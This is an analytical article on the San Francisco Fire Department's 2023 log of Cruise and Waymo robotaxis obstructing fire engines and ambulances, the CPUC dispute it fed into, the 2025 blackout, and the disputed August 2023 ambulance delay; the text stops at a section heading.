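# The San Francisco Fire Department's 2023 log of robotaxis obstructing emergency response

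## What the log is and what firefighters recorded

In 2023 the San Francisco Fire Department (SFFD), which also runs most of the city's ambulances, kept a log of problems with robotaxis, cars that carry passengers without a human driver. Cruise, owned by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, ran robotaxis in the city. Firefighters wrote a report when one of the cars held up a fire engine, drove into an emergency scene or damaged equipment, and they had filed 55 reports by early August. The reports became evidence in a dispute over whether California should let both companies expand, which state regulators voted on on August 10. They also provided context for a later report that Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance on August 14.

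Robotaxi service was still limited at the start of 2023. In 2022 state regulators had let Waymo test in San Francisco without a safety driver (an employee at the wheel who can take over) and had let Cruise charge for driverless rides on roughly 30 percent of the city's streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., according to Planetizen's *San Francisco Officials Detail Self-Driving Car ‘Mayhem’ in Letter to State* (2023). Mission Local (2023), a San Francisco news site, reported that the state gave driverless cars permission to drive throughout the city at all hours in December 2022. A veteran firefighter told the site that crews used to meet the cars only after 2 a.m., when it was easy to go around them. In June 2023 Cruise said it had 150 to 300 cars and Waymo would not give a figure, according to a Los Angeles Times story that Firehouse reprinted as *San Francisco Chief Irked with Robotaxis Tangling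 with Firefighters*. By August the city was citing a figure of 390 driverless cars for Cruise alone.

No city body could order robotaxis off the road. According to *Driverless AV Experience in San Francisco* (Velez, 2023), federal regulators set vehicle safety standards, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses the passenger service. For the city, Velez wrote "No authority over AVs specifically" (AVs are autonomous vehicles). The DMV collected collision data and could suspend a permit, but neither state agency tracked robotaxis that blocked streets or got in the way of fire engines.

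Police could not ticket driverless robotaxis for moving violations. *San Francisco's Motion to Stay Resolution* (2023) explains that such a citation is legally a type of arrest in California, and that the procedure requires a driver to sign a notice to appear in court. Police could still issue parking tickets to the cars.

### Getting a driverless car to move

Firefighters can shout or wave to get a human driver out of the way, but to move a robotaxi they have to reach a remote adviser, a company employee who talks to people at the car and sends it guidance. They can do this through the car's intercom, usually after someone has knocked until a window rolls down, or by phoning the company. Darius Luttropp, the SFFD's deputy chief of operations, considered phoning impractical because most firefighters do not carry phones on emergency calls. If the adviser's guidance fails, staff have to drive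 out and fetch the car, which Cruise called a vehicle retrieval event. Cruise counted 177 of these events and put the average time to resolve one at 14 minutes. The City of San Francisco quoted the 14-minute figure in *San Francisco’s Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19145* (2023) and noted that Cruise had not explained when it started timing.

The SFFD's reports show that this help was uneven. On March 21, 2023, a battalion chief knocked on a Waymo car's window "numerous times" and nobody answered. On April 29, a Waymo representative told the crew of Engine 44 that they could not have access to move a car blocking a narrow street and that a technician would have to come. On May 30, another Waymo representative told a battalion chief that only a human could move the car. While the chief waited, the car reversed to the end of the block, made a three-point turn and left. The whole incident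 took about six minutes.

### How the log came about

Luttropp described the system in a sworn declaration that the City of San Francisco filed with the CPUC on August 16, 2023, with copies of the reports attached. Since about April 2022, he said, the department had told firefighters to fill out a form whenever an autonomous vehicle changed how they would normally work in the field, or whenever they thought an encounter was dangerous. Crews usually filled out the form after the emergency, occasionally a few days later. Each form then went up the chain of command to the deputy chief of operations.

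Officers added short notes as they passed reports up the chain of command, and by April 2023 they were getting impatient. "Number 3 today!" one wrote on a report of April 26. Another officer, commenting on the same report, believed that many more incidents were going unreported and was instructing battalion chiefs to make sure crews filed reports. Some of the later growth in the log may therefore come from better reporting. Mission Local said at the time that incidents were happening more often, firefighters were documenting them more often, or both.

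Crews filed the first reports on a general form called "Unusual Occurrence". On June 5, 2023, the department introduced a separate "Autonomous Vehicle Incident" form. Luttropp said it did so because of the volume of reports and to streamline reporting. The new form had fields for the company, the number of cars, the license plates and the time the company took to respond. Senior officers sent back reports that crews had written on the old form, and as a result a minor crash on Lincoln Way on June 12 is in the log twice.

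The public first saw the reports on May 1, when Mission Local published about 15 of them with names redacted. Its columnist Joe Eskenazi wrote only that the site had "obtained" them. In August, on the eve of the CPUC's vote, Mission Local (2023) posted all 55 reports then on file, along with a map. The city's filing a week later included 59 pages of fire department reports, according to SFist's *SF City Attorney Files Motion to Halt Roll Out* (2023).

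The published totals climb fast, though they do not all start from the same date:

- The city cited 18 written reports in comments it sent to the CPUC on May 31.
- The Los Angeles Times counted at least 39 since January 1 in its June story.
- Jeanine Nicholson, the fire chief, testified to 55 on August 7. Mission Local gave the same number as of August 8.
- Luttropp counted "nearly 60" from April 2022 to August 11, 2023.

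A total of more than 70 incidents by early September is harder to trace. The city still used Nicholson's count of 55 in its September 11 application, and on September 19 Representatives Nancy Pelosi and Kevin Mullin cited some 50 incidents that year in a letter to a federal regulator, according to Rep. Kevin Mullin's *Bay Area Lawmakers Want Cruise and Waymo To Turn Over Safety Data* (2023).

None of these figures is an exact count of incidents. At least four incidents appear twice in the set that Luttropp attached. The set also lacks a department report, already published by Mission Local, about a firefighter who broke a robotaxi's window on January 22. Nicholson said in June that firefighters were encountering at least one robotaxi every day, as ABC7 News reported in *SFFD chief is fed up with robotaxis interfering with firefighters* (2023), but they were filing reports far less often.

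Cruise cars appear in about twice as many of the attached incidents as Waymo cars. Cruise also accounted for the large majority of street complaints in the city's wider record in January 2023, but monthly reports about Waymo then rose six-fold during the year, according to SFMTA (2023), the city's transportation agency.

### The five kinds of interference

At a CPUC meeting on August 7, the SFFD sorted its reports into five categories. Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023), in *CPUC Status Conference*, classed two as stopping problems: obstructing travel to an emergency and obstructing the way in or out of a fire station. They classed the other three as driving problems: contact or a near miss with people or equipment, intrusion into the department's operations, and unpredictable behavior near a scene. The forms have no box for the category, and many incidents would fit more than one.

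The oldest entry in the log is a case of obstructed travel. At 4:06 a.m. on April 5, 2022, Engine 12 was heading to a fire with lights and siren on when it came up behind a garbage truck on 17th Street. The engine's driver would normally have pulled around the truck, but a Cruise car drove up in the opposing lane and stopped right alongside it. The engine was stuck until the garbage collector ran back and moved his truck.

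Several more obstructions happened on narrow streets. On April 25, 2023, a Waymo car stopped about ten feet in front of Truck 11 on Roanoke Street, which has a single lane between parked cars. An officer asked the remote adviser to send the car into a driveway. The adviser replied "yes, I understand," but the car didn't move. The truck backed out and took another street, but another unit cancelled the call before the truck arrived. On June 15, a Waymo car with three people inside stopped on Julian Avenue in front of Rescue 2, which was on its way to a medical call. The occupants got out, but the car still blocked the street, and the crew reported a delay of about four minutes.

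Waymo cars blocked Engine 2 in its Powell Street station during two medical calls within three days. On June 5, at 8:08 a.m., a car with a passenger was standing in front of the engine bay when a call came in for a patient short of breath. The passenger got out and walked away. A firefighter climbed in and spoke to a Waymo employee, who seemed "flustered" and was trying to override the car. The car took over two minutes to move. On June 7, at 7:47 a.m., another Waymo car blocked the same bay for over eight minutes during a call for a fall. Luttropp said that when an engine cannot get out, the department commonly sends another of the same type, almost always from farther away.

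On May 4, a driverless car blocked Engine 36 from leaving its station on Mission Street. The crew got out and tried to get the car to move. The alarm turned out to be for a dumpster fire that another engine was handling. The car drove off only after Engine 36 had backed into its bay. The report does not identify the company.

Late on July 13, the crew of Truck 3 were preparing to back into their station on Post Street, with warning lights on and spotters in the road, when a Cruise car came toward them without slowing. A spotter jumped out of the way and shouted to the truck's driver, and the car sped past. On March 21, a Waymo car moved over to let a battalion chief's SUV pass on Dolores Street, then turned back toward it and sped up. The chief accelerated to get away.

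Fire hoses were the equipment most at risk. On June 12, 2022, a driverless car that an officer identified as Cruise's stopped completely at water-filled hoses lying across Anza Street, then drove over them at 10 to 15 miles an hour without breaking anything. On May 9, 2023, a Cruise car ran over several lengths of hose outside Station 2 during a drill and damaged a gorter and a wye, two fittings that let crews run several smaller hoses. An officer estimated the damage at several thousand dollars.

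California law forbids driving over a fire hose, and the danger depends on whether there is water in it. An empty hose is loose enough to catch in a wheel and wrap around the axle. The car then drags the hose, which can sweep nearby firefighters off their feet. Luttropp knew of a San Francisco firefighter who suffered a traumatic brain injury this way in an accident with a non-autonomous vehicle. A full hose is under pressure and can burst under the car's weight, which cuts off water to the fire. Even if it doesn't burst, it can roll or shift under people working nearby.

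**Intrusion into operations**

On January 22, a Cruise car kept rolling toward hoses and firefighters at a fire on the 1300 block of Hayes Street. It stopped only after a firefighter yelled at it twice, banged on the hood and finally smashed a window. Two days later, at nearby Laguna and Hayes, another Cruise car drove up fast and stopped between a fire engine and its crew, on top of their hose. The crew could not move it. An officer reached the remote operator over the intercom, and it took another five minutes to get the car off the hose.

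The windstorm of March 21 led to four reports that day, more than on any other date. The most alarming described an incident on Clay Street, where falling trees had brought down the overhead wires that power the city's trolleybuses. Muni, the city's transit service, had cut the current, and Engine 41 had closed the block with caution tape and sandwich boards. Two Cruise cars drove through the tape, caught a low-hanging wire on their roof equipment and dragged it half a block uphill, through a second line of tape, until the tension in the wire stopped them. Two Cruise employees came out, took manual control and backed the cars down the hill to free the wire. The officer who wrote the report did not record how long this took, but he noted that the incident would have been much more hazardous if the wire had been live.

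At 3:50 a.m. on July 14, Truck 5 reached a burning apartment building on Post Street with people inside and flames coming out of a top-floor window. A Cruise car stopped in the middle of the street with its hazard lights on was blocking both places where the truck could have raised its aerial ladder. The crew waited 30 seconds, gave up on the ladder and parked on the far side of the street. The car then drove on. The wait was short compared with others in the log, but this is one of the few entries in which a robotaxi clearly prevented a crew from using a tool at a serious fire.

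On July 26, another Cruise car stood for about 30 minutes beside an engine at 18th Avenue and Balboa Street, where a firefighter was handling large hoses for a working fire. The city later told the CPUC that someone directed the car out remotely after 30 minutes. The firefighters reported that they did not contact Cruise and that the car "drove away", and they did not mention remote help.

On August 5, a Waymo car drove into the scene of a car fire at the Legion of Honor, an art museum, and stopped between the burning car and the fire engine. Firefighters had to carry a full hose around the Waymo car. They recorded a response time of 25 minutes for Waymo's staff. Before the staff arrived, members of Truck 14 got in, switched the car to manual mode and moved it.

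The log also describes robotaxis driving unpredictably near emergency scenes. On May 6, a Cruise car stopped behind a battalion chief's SUV on Bush Street for 20 minutes, then swung into the next lane and narrowly missed a firefighter who was putting gear back on an engine. On July 15, another Cruise car was boxed in on 9th Avenue and spent about ten minutes edging forward, back and sideways. An ambulance and a fire truck could not get through until the car parked in a gap by a driveway.

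Early on August 6 a Cruise car tried to drive through the scene of a crash on Cesar Chavez Street, where firefighters were treating an injured police officer and another driver. An officer moved the patrol car that was shielding the scene, and the crews switched off their warning lights, so that the Cruise car could reset and turn away.

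## The fire department's case, the companies' case, and what the numbers can show

On August 7, 2023, three days before their vote, the CPUC's commissioners questioned the fire department and both companies at a public meeting. Genevieve Shiroma, the commissioner in charge of the robotaxi rules, had called the meeting to find out how the cars operated around emergency crews. She opened by noting that none of the reported incidents had injured anyone, so the two sides argued about delay and risk, and about how much one could conclude from the log.

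### The fire department's case

Nicholson told the commissioners she was not "anti-technology" and accepted that cars that never speed or drive drunk could make streets safer. She objected that they delayed her crews. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Reporters' Transcript* (2023) records her saying that a fire can double in size in one minute. A crew stuck behind a robotaxi may therefore arrive at a larger fire, with more danger to residents and firefighters. Delay also matters for medical calls, which make up about 80 percent of the department's total. The city's slides, by Nicholson and colleagues, included the saying "Time is muscle" about heart attacks.

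For the same reason, the department complained that reaching a remote adviser took too long. Luttropp said "immediate" did not mean 30 seconds or 14 minutes. Nicholson said crews had needed to "babysit" cars for 30 minutes at a time. Julia Friedlander, who managed automated driving policy for the city's transportation agency, said even calls to the companies from the 911 dispatch center sometimes went unanswered for several minutes.

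He was less critical of the companies' training, but thought it covered the wrong problem. When the companies first approached the department in 2019 and 2020, firefighters assumed the cars would get out of their way. They worried about crashes, so the training taught them how to cut open an electric car without electrocuting themselves. By 2023 the problem was cars driving into fire scenes. Each company also had its own procedures, and a commissioner mentioned that California had licensed 41 companies, which Luttropp had not known.

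The city wanted robotaxis to obey firefighters, police and traffic officers immediately. It also wanted them to stay out of emergency scenes, through geofences (electronic boundaries used to make cars leave or avoid an area) and better recognition of caution tape, cones and wires. It asked for public data on interference, and asked the CPUC to let the companies expand in steps, depending on their performance. Friedlander said the companies would be ready for broad expansion when the number of fire department reports was falling, but it had just risen from 50 to 55 over a weekend.

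### The companies' case

Cruise and Waymo defended their cars by citing their crash records. Cruise said its cars had been in 54 percent fewer collisions than human drivers in a comparable setting, and in 73 percent fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury. Waymo cited a study of its first million driverless miles that found no collisions with injuries, and said early results from an insurance study also favored its cars. If these figures hold up, the safety benefit is large. But they do not measure the obstruction the fire department complained about, because a car can block an ambulance without hitting anything.

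Both companies said that trouble at emergencies was rare. Cruise counted 168,000 encounters with emergency scenes from January 1 to July 18, 2023, and said its cars got through 98 to 99 percent of them on their own. Remote advisers resolved all but 17 of the rest. Waymo said its cars met an active emergency vehicle about once every hundred miles, or more than 30,000 times in 3 million driverless miles, and that firefighters noticed nothing unusual in the overwhelming majority of cases.

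These two counts cannot be measuring the same thing. Cruise's count equals about one encounter every 12 miles, roughly eight times Waymo's rate. Cruise's percentages also imply that a car needed a remote adviser's help in between 1,700 and 3,400 encounters, or about 8 to 17 a day. Most of these may have lasted seconds, but Cruise gave no breakdown by duration.

**Why the cars stopped and stayed put**

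Some stops were deliberate. Greg Dieterich, Cruise's general manager for San Francisco, said a Cruise car would normally pull over for an emergency vehicle. If it detected a siren but not the vehicle itself, it would stop before the next intersection. In rare cases it would stop in its lane. Cruise also said it had learned that police sometimes want a car to stay where it is while firefighters want it moved.

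Robert Mason, the administrative law judge at the meeting, asked why the companies could not drive a stuck car away by remote control. David Margines of Waymo answered that the signal takes time to travel in both directions, so an instruction to brake could arrive too late. Waymo's advisers therefore suggest a path, and the car's software determines whether it is safe to follow. Cruise's advisers could not drive the cars either. These limits help explain log entries in which an adviser understood the request but the car didn't move.

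When remote help failed, the companies sent staff. Cruise had 177 vehicle retrieval events over almost 2.1 million driverless miles, and 26 of them involved a passenger. The company attributed 54 percent to product problems such as doors, windows and tablets, and 22 percent to interference by the public, including slashed tires. It said the rate was one event per 11,500 miles over the whole period but had improved to one per 30,000 miles in June.

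Cruise also gave a rate of one event per 79,000 miles "when a passenger was on board". This is misleading because the mileage includes trips with nobody inside. Multiplying 79,000 by the 26 events gives about 2.05 million miles, which is nearly all of Cruise's driverless driving. Counting only the miles with passengers would give a higher rate of events.

Waymo reported 58 car retrievals from January through June, which took about ten minutes each on average. It counted only trips with public riders, so its 58 is more comparable to Cruise's 26 than to Cruise's 177, although the definitions still differ.

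**The argument that short delays are worth it**

Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, made the company's broadest argument in a Washington Post interview that September, which the City of San Francisco quoted in its application for a rehearing. He contrasted the "15-minute traffic delay" critics were talking about with a massive, measurable benefit to the public. His reasoning is sound in principle, since a city could benefit overall from robotaxis that sometimes hold up traffic if they prevent enough serious crashes.

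The city replied that a delay of 10 or 14 minutes may only frustrate a commuter but could be devastating for someone waiting for a fire engine. It added that one train blocked for 15 minutes can disrupt Muni service for hours. Vogt's argument depends on how often a delay affects an emergency response and how much harm it causes when it does, which neither his crash figures nor the fire department's log could show.

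### What the companies said about particular incidents

The companies said little about particular incidents. Rob Patrick, who led Waymo's work with first responders, said that responders were present at four of its 58 retrievals. He said they were directing traffic at all four, including two where they were directing it away from trees that a major storm had brought down. He added that their presence did not mean the cars had impeded them. Waymo had also reviewed a list of incidents with fire department leaders and shown them software changes that it said would make similar events less likely.

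Cruise searched its 177 retrievals for keywords and found two that involved San Francisco first responders. It said the responders could get around the car in both cases. Cruise employees had to back two cars out of the fallen wires on Clay Street on March 21. If Cruise counted each car separately, that incident alone could account for both retrievals. Prashanthi Raman, the company's vice president for government affairs, acknowledged that Cruise had not had time to verify the data fully or review it by hand.

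Darcie Houck, another commissioner, asked the companies to reconcile their handful of cases with the fire department's much longer list. Raman replied that cars stop for many good reasons and that nobody had defined an "unexpected stop". Friedlander had already given a more useful answer, saying that the city had recently reviewed a few incidents with the companies and that neither company had classed any of them as a retrieval or a formal safety stop. A count of retrievals leaves out a robotaxi that blocks a fire truck and then drives off, as one did on Post Street on July 14. According to Nicholson and colleagues, both companies cited errors by their remote advisers during the city's review.

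Both companies also reported fixes:

- Waymo had put QR codes on its cars that dial the company when a firefighter scans them, and had added recorded messages that announce what the car is about to do. It said it could send a road closure to its whole fleet in less than a minute.
- Cruise had improved how its cars handled caution tape and water-filled hoses, and had hired more field staff. It had recently begun to let first responders drive a car away once an adviser had verified them and unlocked it.
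- Waymo already let first responders drive its cars. It had trained more than 900 San Francisco police officers and firefighters, over 500 of them firefighters. Cruise had not kept attendance records.

Nicholson did not think having her crews drive the cars away was a solution, since they would still have to leave their own work to do it. Luttropp said some of the improvements were only a week or two old and had appeared after the CPUC announced its meetings. By October, the city's Department of Emergency Management was sending the companies electronic notices of active fires that specified how far away to stay. It was still "too early to know" whether the companies' changes were working, according to SFCTA's *San Francisco's Experience with Driverless AVs* (2023), a presentation to the county transportation authority's board.

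### What the log can support as evidence

The log is good evidence that particular incidents happened. Firefighters wrote the reports soon after the events, often with times, street names and license plates, and the companies did not dispute at the meeting that their cars had caused problems. The log is a much weaker measure of how often robotaxis interfered, because crews decided what to report and sometimes reported nothing.

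There was no second source to check the log against. California did not require the companies to report these incidents. Cruise had answered a federal regulator's questions about retrievals and response times, but the answers were blacked out in the public copy, and the city showed the redacted pages on its slides. The department had to rely on what firefighters, other city workers, transit operators and the public happened to report (Mission Local, *SF cops firefighters vent prior to big vote on driverless car expansion*, 2023).

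**Against the number of emergency calls**

Nicholson said the department ran more than 160,000 calls a year, which would be about 96,000 between January 1 and August 7. The 55 reports from that period amount to roughly one for every 1,700 calls, so interference was uncommon even if the true number of incidents was several times higher. The ratio doesn't measure harm, though, because a blocked engine at a dumpster fire and a blocked ladder truck at an apartment fire count the same. A few reports did not involve a call at all, such as the one about the hose damaged in a drill.

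"Well, if it's your family, it's a lot," Nicholson said of the 55. Her point was how severe a single bad case could be, and citing an average doesn't refute that.

**Against the size of the fleet**

At the meeting, Cruise said it ran about 300 cars at night and 100 by day, and Waymo said it ran about 100 at any given time. Together they had around 400 robotaxis on the street at night, which is very few for a city of San Francisco's size. SFCTA estimated that driverless cars drove 0.2 percent of vehicle miles in the city in 2022. Even that is probably too high, because it is based on 7 million miles in one year, while Cruise and Waymo each claimed only a little over 3 million driverless miles in total by August 2023, and Waymo's total included Phoenix. The estimate probably includes test miles with a safety driver.

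A fleet this small was producing seven or eight fire department reports a month. With ten times as many cars and the same rate per car, the department could have expected about 75. This was the strongest argument for expanding in steps, but both companies said their rates of retrieval were falling fast. Waymo reported an 80 percent improvement per mile in June compared with earlier in the year. The city's totals rose over the same months and were highest in June. Both could be true if the fleets drove far more miles, or if people became more willing to report incidents.

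Cruise cars appear in about twice as many log entries as Waymo cars, but Cruise said it had driven about ten times as many driverless miles in the city as all other companies combined. If that is right, Waymo cars appeared in the log about five times as often per mile, and the raw totals cannot show that Cruise's cars were worse. The per-mile rates don't show that Waymo's cars were worse either, because the numbers are small and Cruise ran most of its cars at night, when the streets are emptier.

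**Against the city's wider count of incidents**

San Francisco collected almost 600 reports of robotaxi trouble between June 2022 and June 2023, including erratic driving, illegal moves and stops in traffic. They came from 911 calls, city staff, news stories and social media. The reports show that the firefighters' experience was part of a wider pattern that bus drivers and residents also noticed.

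The counts of 55 and 600 cover different months, and different people collected them in different ways, so dividing one by the other does not show that about 9 percent of incidents affected the fire department. Firefighters were instructed to fill out a form, while a resident stuck behind a stopped car had to decide to call someone. Many callers could not tell which company owned the car.

**Against human drivers**

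Ariel Wolf, general counsel of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, made the best criticism of the city's evidence. He said human drivers double-park, ignore sirens and block streets every day, and nobody had shown the commissioners how often those drivers hold up first responders. Sharon Giovinazzo, who is blind and heads a San Francisco organization for blind people, cited a federal figure of 198 deaths in crashes involving emergency vehicles in 2021.

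Wolf was right that a comparison with human drivers was missing. The department had a form for robotaxis but presented no equivalent count for other cars, so the log cannot show that a robotaxi was more likely than a human driver to block a fire engine. Without that count, the companies also could not show that their cars were less likely to do so. A useful comparison would also need to record how long each blockage lasted, since the department's main complaint was that robotaxis took too long to move.

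### The blackout of December 20, 2025

Two years later, a power failure tested many of these claims on a larger fleet. SFCTA had warned in its 2023 presentation that an outage could disable traffic signals and affect many robotaxis at once. It also noted that a fleet in effect shares a single driver, so all the cars may make the same mistake.

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly 30 percent of San Francisco. Waymo cars stopped at dark intersections and in traffic lanes, and the company suspended service at 5:55 p.m. Waymo's figures, reported in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), show that it had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and that they made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. In 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on without anyone coming to retrieve it.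 People had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. SFCTA later wrote that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis had stalled, confusing the number of stops with the number of cars.

The fire department received 801 calls in the 24 hours from 8 a.m., against a daily average of 507. Its dispatch records identify three responses that Waymo cars affected:

- At the substation fire itself, the first crew arrived at 2:20 p.m. and found a Waymo car blocking traffic. Firefighters had to move it to make room for the units coming behind them.
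- At 5:14 p.m. dispatchers sent an ambulance to a call near Natoma and 7th streets, and a disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way. City staff called Waymo's hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- At 5:32 p.m. firefighters went to a building fire near Grant Avenue. The first unit arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo car blocked another. The city had already sent two electronic messages telling robotaxi companies to avoid the area. A dispatcher who was trying to get the car removed was still on hold at 5:53.

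The ambulance case is much clearer evidence of delay than most of the 2023 log because it comes from time-stamped dispatch records and has a measured result. SFMTA did not report what happened to the patient, so the case does not establish medical harm. The agency also cautioned that it was hard to separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the outage.

The hotline had the same weakness that firefighters described in 2023. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly, as he had during an earlier emergency on June 8, 2025, when five calls to the hotline brought no effective response.

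The blackout also allowed a rare comparison between the city's reports and a company's own count. SFMTA identified 42 separate robotaxi incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, up from six on the previous Saturday. Waymo counted 1,593 stops over nearly the same hours, about 38 for each incident the city identified. The gap supports the fire department's earlier claim that public reports capture only part of what happens, especially when staff are too busy to write them, although many of the stops were probably short and harmless and a quarter of the city's reports mentioned more than one car. The agency gave no yearly total of fire department reports to compare with the 55 from 2023.

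At a hearing of the Board of Supervisors' land use and transportation committee on March 2, 2026, Waymo apologized. It said a surge in its cars' requests for remote assistance had slowed its responses and delayed answers on the hotline, SFCTA reported. It said it had since adjusted its driving software, given hotline staff more training and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first. Waymo and city officials agreed that first responders were having to remove disabled cars too often. The officials said, as Nicholson had in 2023, that this was not the city's job, and Waymo acknowledged their position.

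Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic, how many remote operators it had for each car, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. It had also claimed confidentiality for the detailed records it gave the CPUC, so the city could not check how long each stop lasted or how close it was to an emergency.

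## Whether Cruise cars delayed an ambulance on August 14, 2023

The log's most widely reported entry concerns the death of Sammy Davis, a 69-year-old homeless man. He was fatally injured late on August 14, 2023, four days after the CPUC's vote, near Seventh and Harrison streets in the South of Market district. The ambulance crew reported that Cruise cars had kept them from leaving for the hospital and that the delay had contributed to a "poor patient outcome". Cruise denied causing any delay. Four weeks later, the city announced that one of its own buses had struck Davis and that the fire chief had not attributed his death to Cruise.

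### The scene and the crew's reports

Responders arrived at about 10:45 p.m., according to Popular Science's *Self-driving taxis blocked an ambulance and the patient died*. A fire truck blocked the left lanes of the four-lane, one-way street to protect the crash site. A few minutes later an ambulance pulled up behind a Cruise car that had stopped in the road, the journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote in Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?*

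Davis had a serious head injury, and paramedics put a tourniquet on his left leg. They took him to Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital, about 2.4 miles away. He died 20 to 30 minutes after arriving, according to The New York Times' *Driverless Taxis Blocked Ambulance in Fatal Accident, San Francisco Fire Dept. Says* (2023).

Several responders wrote reports, including two members of the ambulance team, according to Bindman's *Patient dies after robotaxis block San Francisco ambulance*. One of them wrote that two Cruise cars were blocking "the only open lanes for egress" and that the crew could not leave at first because the cars were not moving. The paramedic added, "This delay, no matter how minimal, contributed to a poor patient outcome."

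The crew blamed both the Cruise cars and an empty police car that, according to one report, was also blocking a way out. The ambulance had to wait while responders tried to move the Cruise cars manually or find an officer who could move the police car. Police tried to take over the Cruise cars "but were unsuccessful", according to a report quoted in Silicon Republic's *US reports claim Cruise robotaxis delayed ambulance at fatal accident* (2023).

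### How the reports became news

Forbes reporter Cyrus Farivar obtained the reports and dozens of others from the log through a public records request. Forbes published his story on August 31, more than two weeks after Davis died. The headline included Cruise's denial, and Farivar reported that the company's video showed a free lane beside one of its cars.

Many later headlines were less careful. OECD's *Cruise Robotaxis Block Ambulance, Contributing to Pedestrian Death in San Francisco* (2023), a page in a database of AI incidents, lists dozens of them. Newser's headline was "SF Officials Say Robotaxis Contributed to Person's Death", although the claim came from responders' internal reports. On September 4, protesters outside Cruise's headquarters said a Cruise car had kept an ambulance from reaching the hospital in time to save a patient, according to NBC Bay Area's *Labor Day protest against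 Cruise robotaxis in San Francisco*, but the crew had never claimed that Davis would have lived.

The fire department confirmed to The New York Times that the report was real and said the case was one of more than 70. Nicholson told the paper that "seconds matter" and that the problem was that responders could not reach the patient. She also said she had "yet to see Cruise taking responsibility for anything". Aaron Peskin, president of the Board of Supervisors, was more alarmed by the total number of incidents than by this one, regardless of what led to the death.

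### Cruise's denial and its footage

Cruise said two of its cars came upon the scene. The first left once the light turned green, and the other stopped in its lane "to yield to first responders who are directing traffic", according to the statement in KTVU's *San Francisco Fire Department says Cruise cars hindered life-saving efforts*. Cruise said that traffic kept moving to the right of the stopped car, so the ambulance behind it had a clear path, and that the ambulance left as soon as Davis was on board. The company called it "irresponsible" to shift the blame for the death onto its fleet and said it was trying to give the city its footage, according to SFist's *Cruise Rejects Blame From SFFD's Claim It Blocked First Responders* (2023).

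Cruise would not release the video, which it called proprietary, but it let several news organizations watch it. GM Authority (2023) reported that NBC Bay Area watched 13 minutes of footage and said it matched Cruise's description.

The San Francisco Standard reported that there were three Cruise cars, two of which left while one stayed. The New York Times wrote that one car appeared to have left before responders loaded Davis into the ambulance, while another stood in the right lane until after the ambulance left. Other vehicles, including a second ambulance, passed the stopped car on its right. The ambulance carrying Davis passed it about 90 seconds after he was loaded.

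Lee also saw footage, which showed the two stalled Cruise cars in the same lane, one in front of the other, not blocking two lanes as the crew had said. He still thought the cars had handled the situation poorly, because the rear one was stuck for more than six minutes.

Cruise's explanation that this car was yielding is incomplete. Police had tried to take control of it, and Cruise said an officer spoke to a remote adviser through the car. Cruise managed to guide it away only after the ambulance had left. A human driver who had stopped to yield would probably have moved when an officer asked.

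### The bus that struck Davis

Early news stories and Cruise said a car had hit Davis, which Cruise described as a "human driven car". On September 12, the fire department and SFMTA, which runs Muni, announced in a joint statement that a Muni bus had hit him. The bus was standing on Harrison Street when Davis began to cross mid-block near its rear, SFist reported. As the bus started to move, he fell and it struck him. The agencies said neither the driver nor the passengers had noticed him.

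The agencies also said press reports that Nicholson had blamed Cruise for the death were "inaccurate" and relied on an internal report by a staff member at the scene. Gizmodo's *A Robotaxi Was Blamed for a San Francisco Man's Death* quotes them as writing, "The San Francisco Fire Chief has not attributed this pedestrian death to Cruise AVs." Cruise said it appreciated the clarification.

The statement leaves little doubt that a city bus injured Davis, because the city had no reason to invent a collision with its own bus and Cruise did not dispute it. The statement does not establish whether the driver was at fault.

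Friedman, in *A Bus Driver Killed a Man, the City Blamed Tech*, accused city officials of helping to spread a false story about Cruise. She pointed out that Nicholson had criticized robotaxis in the original Forbes story, saying, "All a car has to do is stop somewhere and we're screwed." Weeks later, the city insisted that Nicholson had never blamed Cruise for the death.

The criticism is partly fair. The fire department confirmed the crew's report and its chief attacked Cruise while the public still believed that a car had hit Davis. Cruise therefore took most of the blame for the death of someone injured in a collision with a city bus. But Friedman offered no evidence that officials already knew about the bus, and they may have found out late if the driver really noticed nothing.

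Some of her other claims are wrong. She wrote that the accusation rested on a single eyewitness, but two members of the ambulance team had reported a delay. She also wrote that the press coverage had led to a partial pause in the robotaxi rollout. The only such pause in her account is the DMV's August 18 order that Cruise halve its fleet, which came about two weeks before the Forbes story.

The bus's involvement is also irrelevant to how the Cruise cars behaved afterward. The cars could still have slowed the paramedics on their way to Davis or to the hospital, and a delay could have affected his chances of survival.

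### Whether the cars slowed the crew's access to Davis

Cruise's best evidence, the 90 seconds, doesn't address Nicholson's complaint about access, because the count starts only once Davis was in the ambulance. If stopped cars had forced the paramedics to park farther away or carry a stretcher around the cars, that delay would have come before the count began. The fire department also told CNBC that its crews had trouble getting to the collision because two Cruise cars were blocking the road, according to a copy of the story on Newsio.

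The rear car was in the way long enough to matter. It was stuck for more than six minutes, and only the last minute or two seem to have come after Davis was loaded into the ambulance. It was therefore probably there for at least four minutes while responders were reaching him, treating him or preparing to move him.

There is little evidence, though, that the stopped car slowed the paramedics on their way to Davis. The passages that news organizations quoted from the crew's reports describe trouble getting out. They mention getting in only as part of a general complaint that Cruise cars "continue to block ingress and egress". A second ambulance drove past the stopped car. The fire truck had also arrived a few minutes before the ambulance, so Davis probably had help even if the paramedics were slow to reach him.

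Knowing when the ambulance stopped, when the paramedics reached Davis and when they finished loading him would help settle the matter. The city published dispatch times for the ambulance that a Waymo car held up in the 2025 blackout, but the public accounts of August 14 do not include comparable times. A delay in reaching Davis is possible but unproven.

### Whether the cars slowed the ambulance's departure

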